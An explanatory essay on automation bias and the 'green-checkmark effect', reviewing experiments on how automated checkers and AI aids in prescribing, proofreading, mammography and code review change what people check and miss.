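# Overreliance on Automated Checkers and the Green-Checkmark Effect

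## What an automated check tests and what a pass means

An automated checker is a program or AI model that tests work for certain kinds of error and reports a pass or a failure. Spell checkers do this for prose, test suites do it for software, and language models now do it for almost any kind of text, including text that other language models wrote. Checkers catch errors that people overlook, but after a pass, people tend to check less carefully themselves and to assume the pass covers more than the checker tested. Much of the research on this behaviour, and most of its vocabulary, comes from aviation and industrial alarm systems, where the checker might be a warning light on an engine.

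Suppose an AI model has written a report with 40 citations. A checker searches a bibliographic database for each one, finds a matching source every time, and puts a green mark beside the entry, so whoever receives the report sees 40 green marks.

The checker tested only whether a published work exists with each entry's title and authors. It did not test whether the source supports the sentence that cites it, so a real paper about sleep in mice would pass even if it were cited for a claim about sleep in nurses. It also did not test sentences without citations, which may make up most of the report.

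It is still worth checking that cited sources exist. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions a court brief that lawyers submitted without knowing that a language model had invented six of its case citations. A working existence check would have flagged all six, but it would have passed citations to real cases that held the opposite of what the brief claimed.

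### The parts of a check

A check has five parts: the work, the specification, the test, the verdict and the person who reads the verdict. The work is whatever the checker receives, which can be less than people assume. In the example, the checker received a list of 40 references but not the body of the report.

The specification states what the work is supposed to do, and the checker tests the work against it. For a check of a report's source list, the specification amounts to "every source on the list exists". The reader wants to know much more, roughly that the report's claims are true and that its sources support them, but nobody wrote that down in a form a database search could apply. The test is the procedure, here a search plus a rule for what counts as a match. A loose rule will accept an invented title that resembles a real one, and a strict rule will reject a real source because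 of a typo in an author's name.

The verdict omits nearly all of this information. A green mark looks the same whether the specification was narrow or broad and whether the matching rule was strict or loose. Readers have to fill in the missing details and may get them wrong.

In breast screening, some clinicians use software that highlights suspicious areas on an X-ray. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, explain that the designers meant the highlights only to draw attention to those areas, not to count as diagnostic evidence. The procedure therefore did not allow clinicians who had already decided to recall a patient for further tests to cancel the recall after seeing the highlights. Without such a rule, clinicians can easily treat an unmarked X-ray as a healthy one.

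A check's coverage is the properties and parts of the work that it tests. The citation checker covers only one property of 40 references in the report.

### Five kinds of checker

The simplest spell checkers compare each word with a list and underline any that are missing from it. If someone types "form" instead of "from", the word passes because "form" is on the list. Newer versions also check the neighbouring words and catch some of these mistakes. Most spell checkers show nothing when a word passes.

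Software tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with those a programmer expected. A pass means that the program gave the expected results on those inputs, but it could still fail on others. Many teams use continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests the software each time someone submits a change and typically shows a green mark beside the change when every test passes. Programmers use "coverage" in a narrower sense than the one above, to mean the share of the code that runs during the tests, so a line can count as covered even if no test checks what it did.

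Static analysers inspect code without running it, so they can examine paths through the program that no test exercised. They search for patterns that tend to cause trouble, such as a variable that the program reads before setting its value, or user input that reaches a database command unfiltered. But no program can determine exactly, for all possible code, whether such problems occur, so analysers approximate, which leads to false alarms, missed errors or both.

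Proof checkers such as Lean and Rocq verify that every step of a formal proof follows from the rules of logic. A pass from a proof checker establishes more than a pass from any other checker described here. It shows that the theorem, exactly as stated, follows from its axioms, provided that the checker's code and the rest of its trusted base are correct. The formal statement may still not say what its writer meant.

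AI judges are language models that read a piece of work along with instructions for assessing it. In the citation example, a judge could open each source and assess whether it supports the claim, which none of the other four kinds of checker can do. The drawback is that the specification is a paragraph of ordinary language, and the test depends on how the model applies it. A judge may give different verdicts on the same work. It can catch many kinds of error, but nobody can list in advance which ones.

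### Four outcomes and two kinds of human error

Any check that ends in pass or fail has four possible outcomes.

| | The work is correct | The work contains an error |
|---|---|---|
| The checker passes it | Correct pass | False pass |
| The checker fails it | False alarm | Correct failure |

False passes happen for two reasons. Sometimes the test makes a mistake, as when the citation checker matches an invented source to a real one with a similar title. In other cases the test works correctly but doesn't cover the error, as when a mouse study is cited for a claim about nurses. A better matching rule would prevent only the first kind. The reader sees the same green mark in both cases.

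*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on research into "automation bias", distinguishes omission errors from commission errors. People make an omission error when they fail to notice a problem because an automated aid did not detect it. They make a commission error when they follow an automated warning or instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. Someone who publishes the report with the mouse study still in it because the mark was green makes an omission error. If the checker wrongly fails a real source and the writer deletes it without looking it up, that is a commission error. People also overlook problems when they have no aid, so Skitka compared people with and without one on the same events.

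Automation bias here means using an automated cue in place of one's own search for information, which can lead to errors of commission or omission. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* uses the term the same way. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, instead ties it to wrong advice and treats missing advice separately. Ibrahim and colleagues note that researchers often describe overreliance as errors of commission. That description fits a person who accepts a language model's wrong answer, but it fits less well when the person's mistake is to stop looking because a checker found nothing.

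"Complacency" is the most loaded of these words. Alberdi and colleagues object that it puts the blame on the operator before anyone has examined the tool or the workload. Their study of breast screening found signs of automation bias in clinicians who said they mistrusted the software. An omission error after a pass therefore doesn't show that the person was lazy, or even trusted the checker.

### Reliance and compliance

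People respond differently when a checker raises an alarm than when it does not. Joachim Meyer, an engineer who studies warning systems, found hints of this in an experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001). His *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) set out the full distinction between compliance, which is acting on an alarm, and reliance, which is acting as if all is well when the checker is silent or passes the work.

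Responding to a green mark is a matter of reliance because the mark calls for no action. A reader who sees 40 of them checks nothing, or checks less than they otherwise would. "Green-checkmark effect" is a convenient label, not an established technical term, for the reduced checking and inflated belief in correctness that accompany a visible pass.

Meyer's analysis also yields a rule for how people should respond to a checker. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) restates it. Compliance should depend on the positive predictive value, which is the probability that there is an error when the checker reports one. Reliance should depend on the negative predictive value, which is the probability that there is no error when the checker reports none. Neither response should depend on the other figure.

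A spell checker might underline 20 words in a 1,000-word text, of which five are misspelled and 15 are surnames. Two of the 980 words it doesn't underline are wrong. An alarm from this checker is right a quarter of the time, so the writer should look at each underlined word before changing it. A pass is right 978 times out of 980, so the writer can reasonably leave the other words alone, unless a single wrong word would do serious harm. The false alarms on surnames don't give the writer a reason to reread the rest.

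People adjust their reliance on an aid, at least roughly, to how many errors it misses. In *Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey had 65 engineering students run a flight simulation in which an alarm helped them watch four engine gauges. The alarm missed one, two, four or five of every 16 malfunctions, depending on the group, and a fifth group had no alarm. Eye tracking showed that the two groups with the most reliable alarms spent relatively little time looking at the gauges. The group whose alarm missed five in 16 looked at them about as much as the group with no alarm.

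The claim that reliance and compliance are independent has held up less well. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting ball centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The students had to press a key when the gauge's value left the permitted range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. One group worked unaided, and the others heard a synthesized voice announce these failures. For one aided group the voice was always correct. For another it announced all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. For the third it announced only eight of the 40 failures and gave no false alarms. The students knew in advance which kind of error, if any, their aid would make.

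For the group with false alarms, silence always meant that nothing had failed. By Meyer's rule, these students should have ignored the gauge until the voice sounded and given the joystick their full attention. Dixon and colleagues measured joystick error only in the seconds before any failure or alarm, and it averaged 243 in this group, against roughly 100 to 130 among students with a perfect aid or none. The students were evidently watching the gauge during the silence. Misses had the narrower effect the rule predicts. Students whose aid missed failures watched the gauge more, and their joystick error rose to 182, but they reacted to the voice in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as students with the perfect aid (0.41). The group with false alarms took 1.69 seconds.

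The experiment was small, with eight students per group, and the difference in joystick error between the two faulty aids was not statistically significant. It shows that false alarms damage reliance, but not whether they damage it more than misses do. The aids were also extreme, each constantly making only one kind of error. One explanation that Dixon and colleagues consider is that a voice that sounds in 72 of 80 trials may be distracting. Another is that a false alarm is so noticeable that it lowers trust in the aid as a whole.

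Wiczorek and colleagues removed most of these complications. Sixty students looked at blurred grids of nine digits, each for two seconds, and said whether a 3 was among them. In the aided trials, a red or green cue came first, so a pass was as visible as an alarm. Feedback after every trial showed whether the student had answered correctly. Red and green cues were both sometimes wrong. In one pair of groups, the red cues were right 90% of the time, while the green cues were right 75% of the time in one group and 95% in the other. In the other pair, the green cues stayed at 90% and the red cues varied instead.

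The measure comes from signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of detection under uncertainty. A person's threshold is c = −½(z(H) + z(F)), where H is the share of grids with a 3 in which the person reported one, F is the share of grids without a 3 in which the person reported one, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher c means the person demands more evidence before reporting a 3. Reliance is c after a green cue minus c with no cue, so it is zero for someone green cues do not influence.

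As the rule requires, compliance did not change detectably with the accuracy of the green cues. But reliance did change with the accuracy of the red ones. Students relied on the green cues when 95% of the red cues were right and not at all when 75% were, although the green cues were right 90% of the time in both groups. The students saw every cue and every mistake, so a difference in visibility can't explain the asymmetry. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear missing something more than they fear a false alarm, so that any fault in the aid makes them look for themselves. These students were not overreliant either, since in all four groups they would have told the grids apart better by simply following the cues.

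The citation checker will seldom fail a source that exists, so its red marks are nearly always right. Students in the experiments trusted green cues under that same condition. If the asymmetry carries over to documents and code, which neither experiment tested, readers may trust the checker's green marks too, although the accuracy of the red marks has no bearing on whether a green-marked source supports its claim. A green cue in the experiments meant only that there was no 3 in the grid, but readers can interpret the checker's 40 green marks in different ways. If four of the 40 sources fail to support their claims, all 40 marks are right about existence but only 36 are right about support, so the reliance that suits the first question is too much for the second.

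## How a passing check changes what people look for

A false pass does harm when the person who reads it would otherwise have found the error. Researchers can measure that harm, as in Skitka's work, by comparing how often people with and without the checker miss the same error. They have made this comparison with prescriptions, a business letter and mammograms, and each time the people with the checker missed more.

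### Errors that people find without help

Prescribing software in hospitals warns doctors when a medicine looks dangerous for a particular patient. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues tested what happens when no warning appears. They gave nine patient histories, each with a list of medicines to prescribe, to 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees. One medicine on each list was wrong for the patient, for example because of a harmful dose or an interaction with another drug. A pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal and five as serious.

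In three of the scenarios, the software raised an alert on the wrong medicine. In another three, it had no alerts, and the students knew this. In the other three, it raised an alert on a safe medicine but not on the wrong one.

Students missed the error in 49.1% of scenarios without alerts, 8.3% with correct alerts, and 77.8% when the software passed the wrong medicine. The software therefore prevented about 41 errors per 100 scenarios when it was right and added about 29 when it was wrong, so whether it helps overall depends on how often it is right.

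The researchers had told the students that the alerts were occasionally incorrect and that they should always double-check against a drug reference, which opened from the same screens. They did not say which kinds of error the software tested for, so a student who saw no alert on a dose couldn't know whether the software had checked the dose and accepted it or didn't check doses at all.

The 77.8% may reflect the effect of a false alarm as well as that of a pass, because each of those scenarios contained both. Whenever the software was on, it raised one alert per scenario, and every scenario held one error. A student who removed the flagged medicine had dealt with one apparent problem and may have seen no reason to look for another. Students left out the safe medicine in 64.3% of these scenarios, against 7.4% of the scenarios without alerts. The data can't separate the two effects. Still,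 it is not unusual for a checker to flag some harmless things and miss some harmful ones in the same piece of work.

The students were also inexperienced, the patients were fictional, and the software was wrong in half of the scenarios where it was on. Lyell and colleagues expected longer medicine lists and interruptions to increase overreliance, but found no such effect. The longer lists may not have been harder, since without alerts students missed 48.3% of the errors on long lists and 45.8% on short ones.

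A proofreading experiment at a university in the north-eastern United States suggests that a faulty checker harms the work of people who are good at a task at least as much as that of people who are less skilled. The researchers asked 65 students to edit a business letter in Word 2003, 37 of them with the spelling and grammar checker on and 28 with it off. The letter contained five errors that the checker flagged, five that it missed (such as "role-out" for "roll-out") and five correct passages that it flagged anyway. The researchers split the students into stronger and weaker halves by their verbal scores on admission tests.

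The checker helped the weaker students catch up with the stronger ones on the errors it flagged. On the errors it missed, the stronger students were clearly better with the checker off, but with it on they left about twice as many of these errors in the letter and did no better than the weaker students. The researchers had predicted that the weaker students would suffer most. Each of the four groups had fewer than 20 people or so, which makes the size of the effect uncertain, but its direction is easy to explain. Weak proofreaders find few of these errors on their own, so they lose little by relying on the software.

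Breast-screening staff are even more experienced. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, studied British film readers, the clinicians who decide from an X-ray whether to recall a woman for more tests. CAD (computer-aided detection) software marks suspicious areas on the X-ray. The researchers originally wanted only to estimate how often readers fail when the software fails, so they chose 60 cases, 30 of them cancers, that included many of its mistakes. Of the 30 cancers, the software had marked the right place in ten, only wrong places in 11, and nothing in nine.

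Twenty readers worked through the cases with the software's output and recalled 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% for readers using the same software in an earlier trial. To check whether the cases were just hard, the researchers gave them to 19 other readers without the software's output, and these readers recalled 68%. The two groups differed most on the nine cancers the software hadn't marked, of which readers recalled 21% with its output and 46% without it. On the 11 cancers where the software had marked only the wrong place, they recalled 53% with its output and 66% without it.

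Six of the senior readers then reviewed the cancers again, knowing where each one was. From their judgements, the researchers concluded that six of the 30 were probably invisible on X-ray. Excluding those raised the scores, but readers still did worse with the software's output, recalling 33% of the remaining unmarked cancers compared with 54% without it.

The researchers planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they could not assign readers to the two groups at random. The readers with the software also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers (81% against 90%), where the marks should have helped them, and fewer healthy women (10% against 14%). Neither difference was statistically significant, but both would fit a group that was less inclined to recall anyone. Differences between the readers may therefore explain part of the 25-point gap, but probably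 not all of it, since the gap on the correctly marked cancers was only nine points.

The readers had some reason to trust an X-ray without marks. The software put about two marks on the average case and marked most healthy women's X-rays somewhere, so an unmarked one stood out. All 20 readers had taken part in the earlier trial, where each set of 60 cases contained between seven and 13 unmarked ones, and only one or two of those were cancers. The new set contained 27 unmarked cases, nine of them cancers. Readers who had learned that an unmarked X-ray nearly always meant a healthy woman were now applying that rule to a set where it failed for one unmarked case in three. Few seem to have noticed the change. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the software had missed the same share of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than before because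 they had seen fewer distracting ones.

This doesn't fit easily with the digit-grid experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, in which students stopped relying on green cues once a quarter of the red ones were wrong. The mammography software raised far more false alarms than that, yet the readers still appear to have relied on the absence of an alarm. One difference is that the students learned after every grid whether they had been right, while a film reader doesn't find out at the time that she has missed a cancer.

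### Looking at less

Trafton Drew of Brigham & Women's Hospital in Boston and his colleagues recorded eye movements while 47 people without radiology training searched simulated X-ray images for targets. Half of them had an aid that marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the other objects. According to Health Imaging's *Missing the mark*, a news report on the study, people with the aid looked at a smaller share of the image. They found 97% of the targets it marked and 56% of those it didn't. People without the aid found 81%.

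They still found more targets overall with the aid. It made them miss many unmarked targets, but the additional marked targets they found more than made up for this. Three-quarters of the targets were marked, so their overall rate was 0.75 × 97% + 0.25 × 56%, or about 87%.

In a second experiment, Drew and colleagues made the targets hard to tell apart from the other objects. People with the aid again searched less of the image, but there was no clear increase in missed targets where the aid had failed to mark them. Leaving part of an image unsearched matters most when errors are easy to recognise once seen, as with a misspelled name in a long document but not a subtle flaw in an argument.

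Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with current AI software and professional readers. Sánchez (2026) summarises the design in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations twice, once with AI prompts and once without, with a break in between. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers detected) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Because the same people read the same cases both ways, the result, unlike that of the British study of 2004, doesn't depend on two groups of readers being alike.

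The eye tracking suggests how this happened. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a radiology news report, describes readers making fewer fixations and looking for less time at cases where the AI had missed a cancer. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the set included 14 false-negative and 14 false-positive cases. Sánchez treats the finding as a signal to follow up because the study used ten readers and a set deliberately heavy in AI errors.

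The table shows the four experiments with usable figures. Each row compares how often people found errors without an aid with how often they found errors that the aid had missed.

| Experiment | Task | Found without an aid | Found when the aid missed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyell and colleagues | Prescribing | 51% | 22% |
| Alberdi and colleagues | Mammograms without marks | 46% | 21% |
| Drew and colleagues | Simulated X-rays | 81% | 56% |
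| Taib and colleagues | Mammograms read with AI | 71% | 39% |

The losses all lie between 25 and 32 percentage points. They are probably this close partly by luck, because the experimenters chose the cases and how often the aid would fail. All four aids failed much more often than any tool people would buy, but the loss per missed error isn't necessarily smaller in practice. Onnasch and colleagues found that people look at the gauges more when their alarm misses more malfunctions, and Lyell and colleagues make the corresponding point that people are less able to catch the failures of accurate automation. Better checkers fail less often, but each failure may be harder for a person to spot.

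These aids also help by narrowing where people look. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) announced a study in which AI made radiologists more accurate at finding breast cancer and let them give more attention to suspicious areas. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that the researchers themselves raised the worry about automation bias, because AI that guides the eye towards some places guides it away from others. Eye tracking alone can't show whether this shift helped, because that depends on where the cancer is.

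Reading times are ambiguous in the same way. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in brain arteries, on 20 scans with and without AI. With AI, their average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds and they found more of the aneurysms. The researchers designed the test around false alarms, so it can't show whether reading faster would make radiologists more likely to miss an aneurysm that the AI overlooked. But many of the radiologists assumed that a commercial product must have been tuned to miss very little, and they showed little concern about what it might miss. Some remarked that having the AI's results promotes complacency.

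### Looking without noticing

Someone can also examine the right place and still fail to see the error. Lyell and colleagues describe earlier experiments on automated decision aids in which some people followed a wrong recommendation even after opening all the information they needed to see that it was wrong. Researchers call this "looking but not seeing". If it happens often, a record that someone opened the source or scrolled through the whole document is weak evidence that they checked it.

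The experiments that Lyell and colleagues cite for looking without noticing concern commission errors. It is harder to establish whether people do this just as often after a pass. The eye-tracking results fit the simpler explanation that people look at less, but they don't rule out looking without noticing, because readers made fewer fixations on the cases that the AI missed but still made some. The prescribing and proofreading experiments can't settle the question, because the researchers counted errors and did not analyse where people looked.

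Alberdi and colleagues raise a third possibility. A reader may notice a faint shadow, be unsure about it, see that the software put no mark there, and decide that it is harmless. In this case, the pass changes the reader's judgement of something they had already noticed. Some of their evidence favours this account. Readers in both the earlier trial and the later study had instructions to study the X-rays in the normal way before turning to the software's output. If they followed these instructions, they had finished searching before they knew which X-rays the software had left unmarked.

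The earlier trial also allowed a comparison of the same reader's decisions on the same case with and without the software, and about 28% of the recall decisions differed. Readers who were unsure about a healthy woman tended to move towards the correct decision, no recall, when they had the software's output. In the later study, too, readers with the software correctly judged 94% of the healthy women whose X-rays had no marks, compared with 88% for readers without it. Treating a missing mark as a second opinion makes people more accurate on healthy women and less accurate on women whose cancer the software missed. The software's designers meant the marks only to draw attention and intended neither effect.

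A cue can affect clinicians even if they haven't decided to trust it. In the experiments in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, people searched mammograms for a cancerous mass using cues that were sometimes wrong. Mild warnings about the cues changed little. When the researchers told people outright not to use the cues, people missed fewer cancers on the wrongly cued images, but this improvement disappeared when cancers were rarer. In every experiment, people still missed more cancers when the cue was wrong. Part of the effect may therefore come from where a mark draws people's eyes, whatever they think of the software.

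The three accounts have different implications for whether a second look will help. Someone who skipped part of the work will find the errors there. Someone who looked but didn't notice a problem may well miss it again, and someone who saw the problem and explained it away has to be persuaded to reconsider.

### A pass that comes with reasons

An AI reviewer usually explains why the work is right, whereas a spell checker that finds no errors gives no reasons. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), researchers at Australia's national science agency, tested how such explanations affect people who check facts that an AI has extracted from documents. They recruited 162 Americans through a crowdworking site. Each judged 15 answers to questions about three news articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what its main finding was. On average 30% of the answers were wrong,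 and the researchers made sure that the wrong ones looked plausible.

One group could check the answer against the full article, and another against the three paragraphs that best matched it. The last group had an explanation from a language model. The researchers told this group that "a different AI" would check the answer and say whether it was correct, but had instructed the model to justify the answer. The model was therefore strongly biased towards passing answers, though it sometimes objected to wrong ones.

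| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |

The second row shows that the explanations saved 20 seconds per answer, and the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. The third row shows the problem. About 70% of the answers were right, so a careful checker should have accepted about 70% of them.

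Each group's acceptance rate and accuracy give a rough estimate of how many wrong answers it accepted. If a group accepted a share r of the right answers and a share w of the wrong ones, and 30% of answers were wrong, its acceptance rate is A = 0.7r + 0.3w and its accuracy is C = 0.7r + 0.3(1 − w). Subtracting C from A removes r and gives w = (A − C + 0.3) / 0.6. By this estimate, people with the full article accepted about 26% of wrong answers and 91% of right ones, people with three paragraphs accepted 19% and 84%, and people with the AI explanation accepted 60% and 98%. People with an explanation accepted nearly every right answer, which kept their overall accuracy respectable even though they accepted more than half of the wrong ones. When Irons and colleagues tested the detection of wrong answers directly, they also found it much worse in this group.

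The group with three paragraphs also had much less to read than the full article, but they caught at least as many errors as the people who had all of it. So a shorter text did not by itself make people miss errors here. Unlike the paragraphs, the explanations came with a verdict. Irons and colleagues similarly distinguish tools that find the relevant evidence and leave the decision to the person from tools that also recommend a decision. The advantage of the paragraphs may not hold for every question. On answers that summarised or combined several parts of an article, people with the full text had the highest accuracy, though their lead over the people with paragraphs was not statistically significant.

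People with the explanations were no more confident in their own judgements than the others, but they trusted the AI that had produced the answers more, at 5.4 on a seven-point scale against 4.1 for people with the full article. They did not trust the explanations more than the others trusted the article or the paragraphs. The passing check had raised their opinion of the work but not of the checker. This inflated belief in correctness is half of the green-checkmark effect, and asking people how much they trust a checker would not have revealed it. Irons and colleagues suggest that accepting more answers may also lead people to conclude that the AI must be good.

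The people in the explanation group could not open the article, so the experiment does not show whether they would have consulted it. They were also crowdworkers with no stake in the data, and a model told to look for faults might have had a different effect from one told to defend the answer.

### When people overrule the machine

Radiologists do not always defer to AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) simulated a screening programme in which two readers see every mammogram and the second has the first one's notes. The first reader for each case was chosen at random to be either an AI or one of five radiologists. Four other radiologists served as second readers for all 220 women. When the first opinion was equally wrong, the odds that the second reader corrected it were about twice as high if it came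 from the AI. Second readers also corrected more errors when they were told who the first reader was (19.1%) than when they were not (13.6%).

The researchers traced the extra corrections mainly to the AI's false positives, where it had drawn a box around something harmless. The second readers knew the AI's general performance, and it raised more false alarms than the radiologists did. Overruling an alarm is a matter of compliance, so this result offers little evidence about reliance on the AI when it has drawn nothing on a breast, and it need not contradict the findings above.

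The published counts allow a rough look at passes. First readers, human and AI together, missed a cancer 52 times, and the second reader missed it again in 32 of those cases (62%). First readers raised a false alarm 394 times, and the second reader upheld 201 of them (51%). These cancers may have been hard for anyone to see, and no one read the cases without a first opinion, so it is unclear how much of the 62% is due to the pass. The counts also don't separate the AI's misses from the radiologists'.

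Scepticism about the AI's alarms led readers to dismiss real cancers. In 13 cases the second reader dismissed a cancer that the AI had correctly marked, which never happened to a cancer that a radiologist had marked. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* reports a similar pattern. The panel that settled disagreements overruled the AI on some women whose cancers were found later, and in about half of these cases the AI had pointed to the right place. A reader can thus be both too suspicious of a checker's alarms and too trusting of its passes, since the checker's false alarms and misses have different causes and she can see only the false alarms.

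The strongest reason not to generalise from the laboratory to all of practice comes from the largest trial, the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez describes. More than 105,000 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists, the standard method. Readers with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading. The trial also counted interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds. Any cancer that readers passed over because the AI had not flagged it would tend to end up in that count. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, and the researchers concluded that AI support was no worse. These totals combine the cancers the AI caught with those it missed, so they can't rule out that readers were less vigilant with mammograms it rated safe, but if they were, the cancers it caught made up for it.

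## Code review after the automatic checks have passed

In the experiments on prescriptions and mammograms, researchers chose the errors and then counted how many of them people missed. Researchers can also study software projects through the public record that ordinary work leaves. On GitHub, a site where many open-source projects keep their code, anyone can look up when a project started to use CI, which changes passed the tests and what reviewers wrote about each change. But a reviewer who studies a change for an hour and finds nothing wrong may leave the same record as one who sees the green mark and approves at once.

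### From submitted change to merged code

A developer who wants to change a program submits the new code as a pull request, a proposal to add it to the project. CI then tests the change and puts a green or red mark on the pull request's page. If the mark is red, the developer usually corrects the code and resubmits it, which restarts the tests. Reviewers read the changed lines, comment on them, and approve the change or ask for corrections. Finally, someone with permission merges the code into the program.

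Reviewers don't have to wait for the tests, and when a change goes through several versions, test runs and comments alternate. But the green checkmark is usually there by the time anyone approves the change. The British film readers had instructions to study each X-ray before looking at the software's output, but GitHub doesn't make code reviewers read a change before they see the test results.

Suppose a developer adds a discount for orders of £100 or more and writes two tests, one for an order of £50 and one for an order of £150. By mistake, the code gives the discount only above £100. Both tests pass and the check mark is green. A reviewer could catch the mistake before it reaches customers by reading the code, or by reading the tests and noticing that neither covers an order of exactly £100.

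### Fewer comments after projects adopt CI

Cassee, Vasilescu and Serebrenik (2020), in *The silent helper*, studied 685 GitHub projects that had adopted Travis CI, then the site's most popular CI service, to test the expectation that CI lets reviewers turn to harder questions that no test can settle. They found that people discussed pull requests less after their projects adopted CI. *State-Of-The-Practice in Quality Assurance in Java-Based Open Source Software Development* (2023) reports an average drop of one review comment per pull request. The number of updates to pull requests did not account for the drop. Cassee and colleagues concluded that people did the same work with less communication, and they called CI a silent helper.

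Rahman and Roy (2018), in *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They analysed the logs of 578,000 builds (automatic runs that assemble and test the software) from more than 1,000 projects, and reported that passed builds encourage more review than failed ones. They suggest that reviewers may be more willing to spend effort on code that already works. Their paper gives the number of builds with and without review comments, so the shares can be calculated.

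| Result of the build | Builds | With review comments | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 400,747 | 164,174 | 41.0% |
| Failed | 94,571 | 39,025 | 41.3% |
| Errored | 78,991 | 27,262 | 34.5% |
| Cancelled | 3,984 | 1,368 | 34.3% |

Passed builds have the most reviews because most builds pass. Reviewers commented on practically the same share of passed and failed builds, and only builds that broke down or were cancelled got less attention. Rahman and Roy also found that the number of comments changed after the build in 8,870 pull requests, and in 5,677 of these (64%) the build had passed. Since 69% of all builds passed, this doesn't suggest that a pass attracts reviewers or keeps them away.

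They also found more comments per build in the quarter of projects that built most often (1.50) than in the quarter that built least often (0.84). But projects that build often are probably busy, with many contributors who would write more comments with or without CI. Even if a pass did attract more reviewers, this would not contradict Cassee and colleagues, because reviewers can be more willing to open a change that has passed and still have less to say about it.

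Wessel and co-authors studied popular projects that had adopted GitHub Actions, GitHub's own automation service. After adoption, people communicated more on pull requests that the project accepted and less on those it rejected. Average communication across all pull requests could therefore rise or fall depending on how many the project rejects.

Comment counts also miss discussion that happens elsewhere. *Effects of Adopting Code Review Bots on Pull Requests to OSS Projects* (It Will Never Work in Theory, 2021) raises this about a study of review bots, whose researchers had no access to email or messaging. Comments might also have declined over the same years without CI. *The silent helper* covers projects that adopted CI, whereas *Studying the impact of CI on pull request delivery time* also follows a control group that never did. But that study measured how quickly projects delivered changes,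 so it doesn't show what happened to comments.

### Comments that nobody needs to write any more

Reviewers may leave fewer comments because CI now reports problems they used to point out themselves, namely code that doesn't compile or that breaks an existing feature, often before they open the page. If those are the only comments that have disappeared, nothing has been lost.

*The Impact of a Continuous Integration Service on the Delivery Time* (2023) analyses 578 statements from project participants about CI and code review. In 335 (58%), people said that CI influences review, and in 87 (15%) they said it does not. The reason they gave most often was automation, with 139 mentions. Higher confidence was mentioned 43 times and is harder to classify. It is reasonable if code that passes the checks is better code, but people influenced by the green-checkmark effect would also feel more confident.

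Vasilescu and Yu studied historical data from GitHub and found that CI let teams accept more contributions from outsiders without an observable loss of code quality. This is good evidence that adopting CI does no great harm overall, but weaker evidence about reviewers because, as with the Swedish screening trial, a good overall result could hide errors that people stopped catching.

A better test of the innocent explanation is whether reviewers also stopped making comments that a machine cannot make. Test files are a good place to look. CI reports a test that crashes or fails, but only someone who reads the test file will see that the tests for the discount leave out an order of exactly £100. Test files are also part of the trusted base, since a green mark means little if the tests are wrong. Earlier research on three large projects had found them no less prone to defects than the rest of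 the code.

*Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (Sun, Wu et al., 2026) studied reviews in six large projects that had adopted GitHub Actions. In pull requests that changed both test files and production files, which do the program's work, reviewers commented on 35.9% of the production files and 26.7% of the test files. The odds of a comment were therefore 1.54 times as high for a production file as for a test file.

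To see whether GitHub Actions changed the balance, they tracked the logarithm of this ratio for a year before and a year after each project adopted it, and looked for a jump at the adoption date. Across all six projects, it jumped by 0.283 towards production files, but chance could easily produce a jump that size (p = 0.537). They then excluded VSCode, Microsoft's code editor, because only 236 of its 24,796 comments were on test files. Without it, the jump was 0.329 (p = 0.007), which corresponds to an odds ratio about 39% higher. Excluding VSCode was sensible, since a ratio based on so few test comments swings widely from month to month. But the researchers decided to do so after seeing the first result, so the second p-value is less convincing than it looks.

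The results for single projects are clearer. In the data tools Pandas and Spark, the typical share of changed test files that received a comment dropped when the projects adopted GitHub Actions, and so did the number of comments per test file. In Spark, both kept falling afterwards. In Flink, VSCode and TensorFlow, the monthly medians were at or near zero both before and after adoption, so they had little or no room to fall. A cruder measure, the share of pull requests whose changed test files got no comments, went up in TensorFlow too. Sun and colleagues' abstract describes a sharp pivot towards production code, which is fair for Pandas and Spark but not for the six projects as a group.

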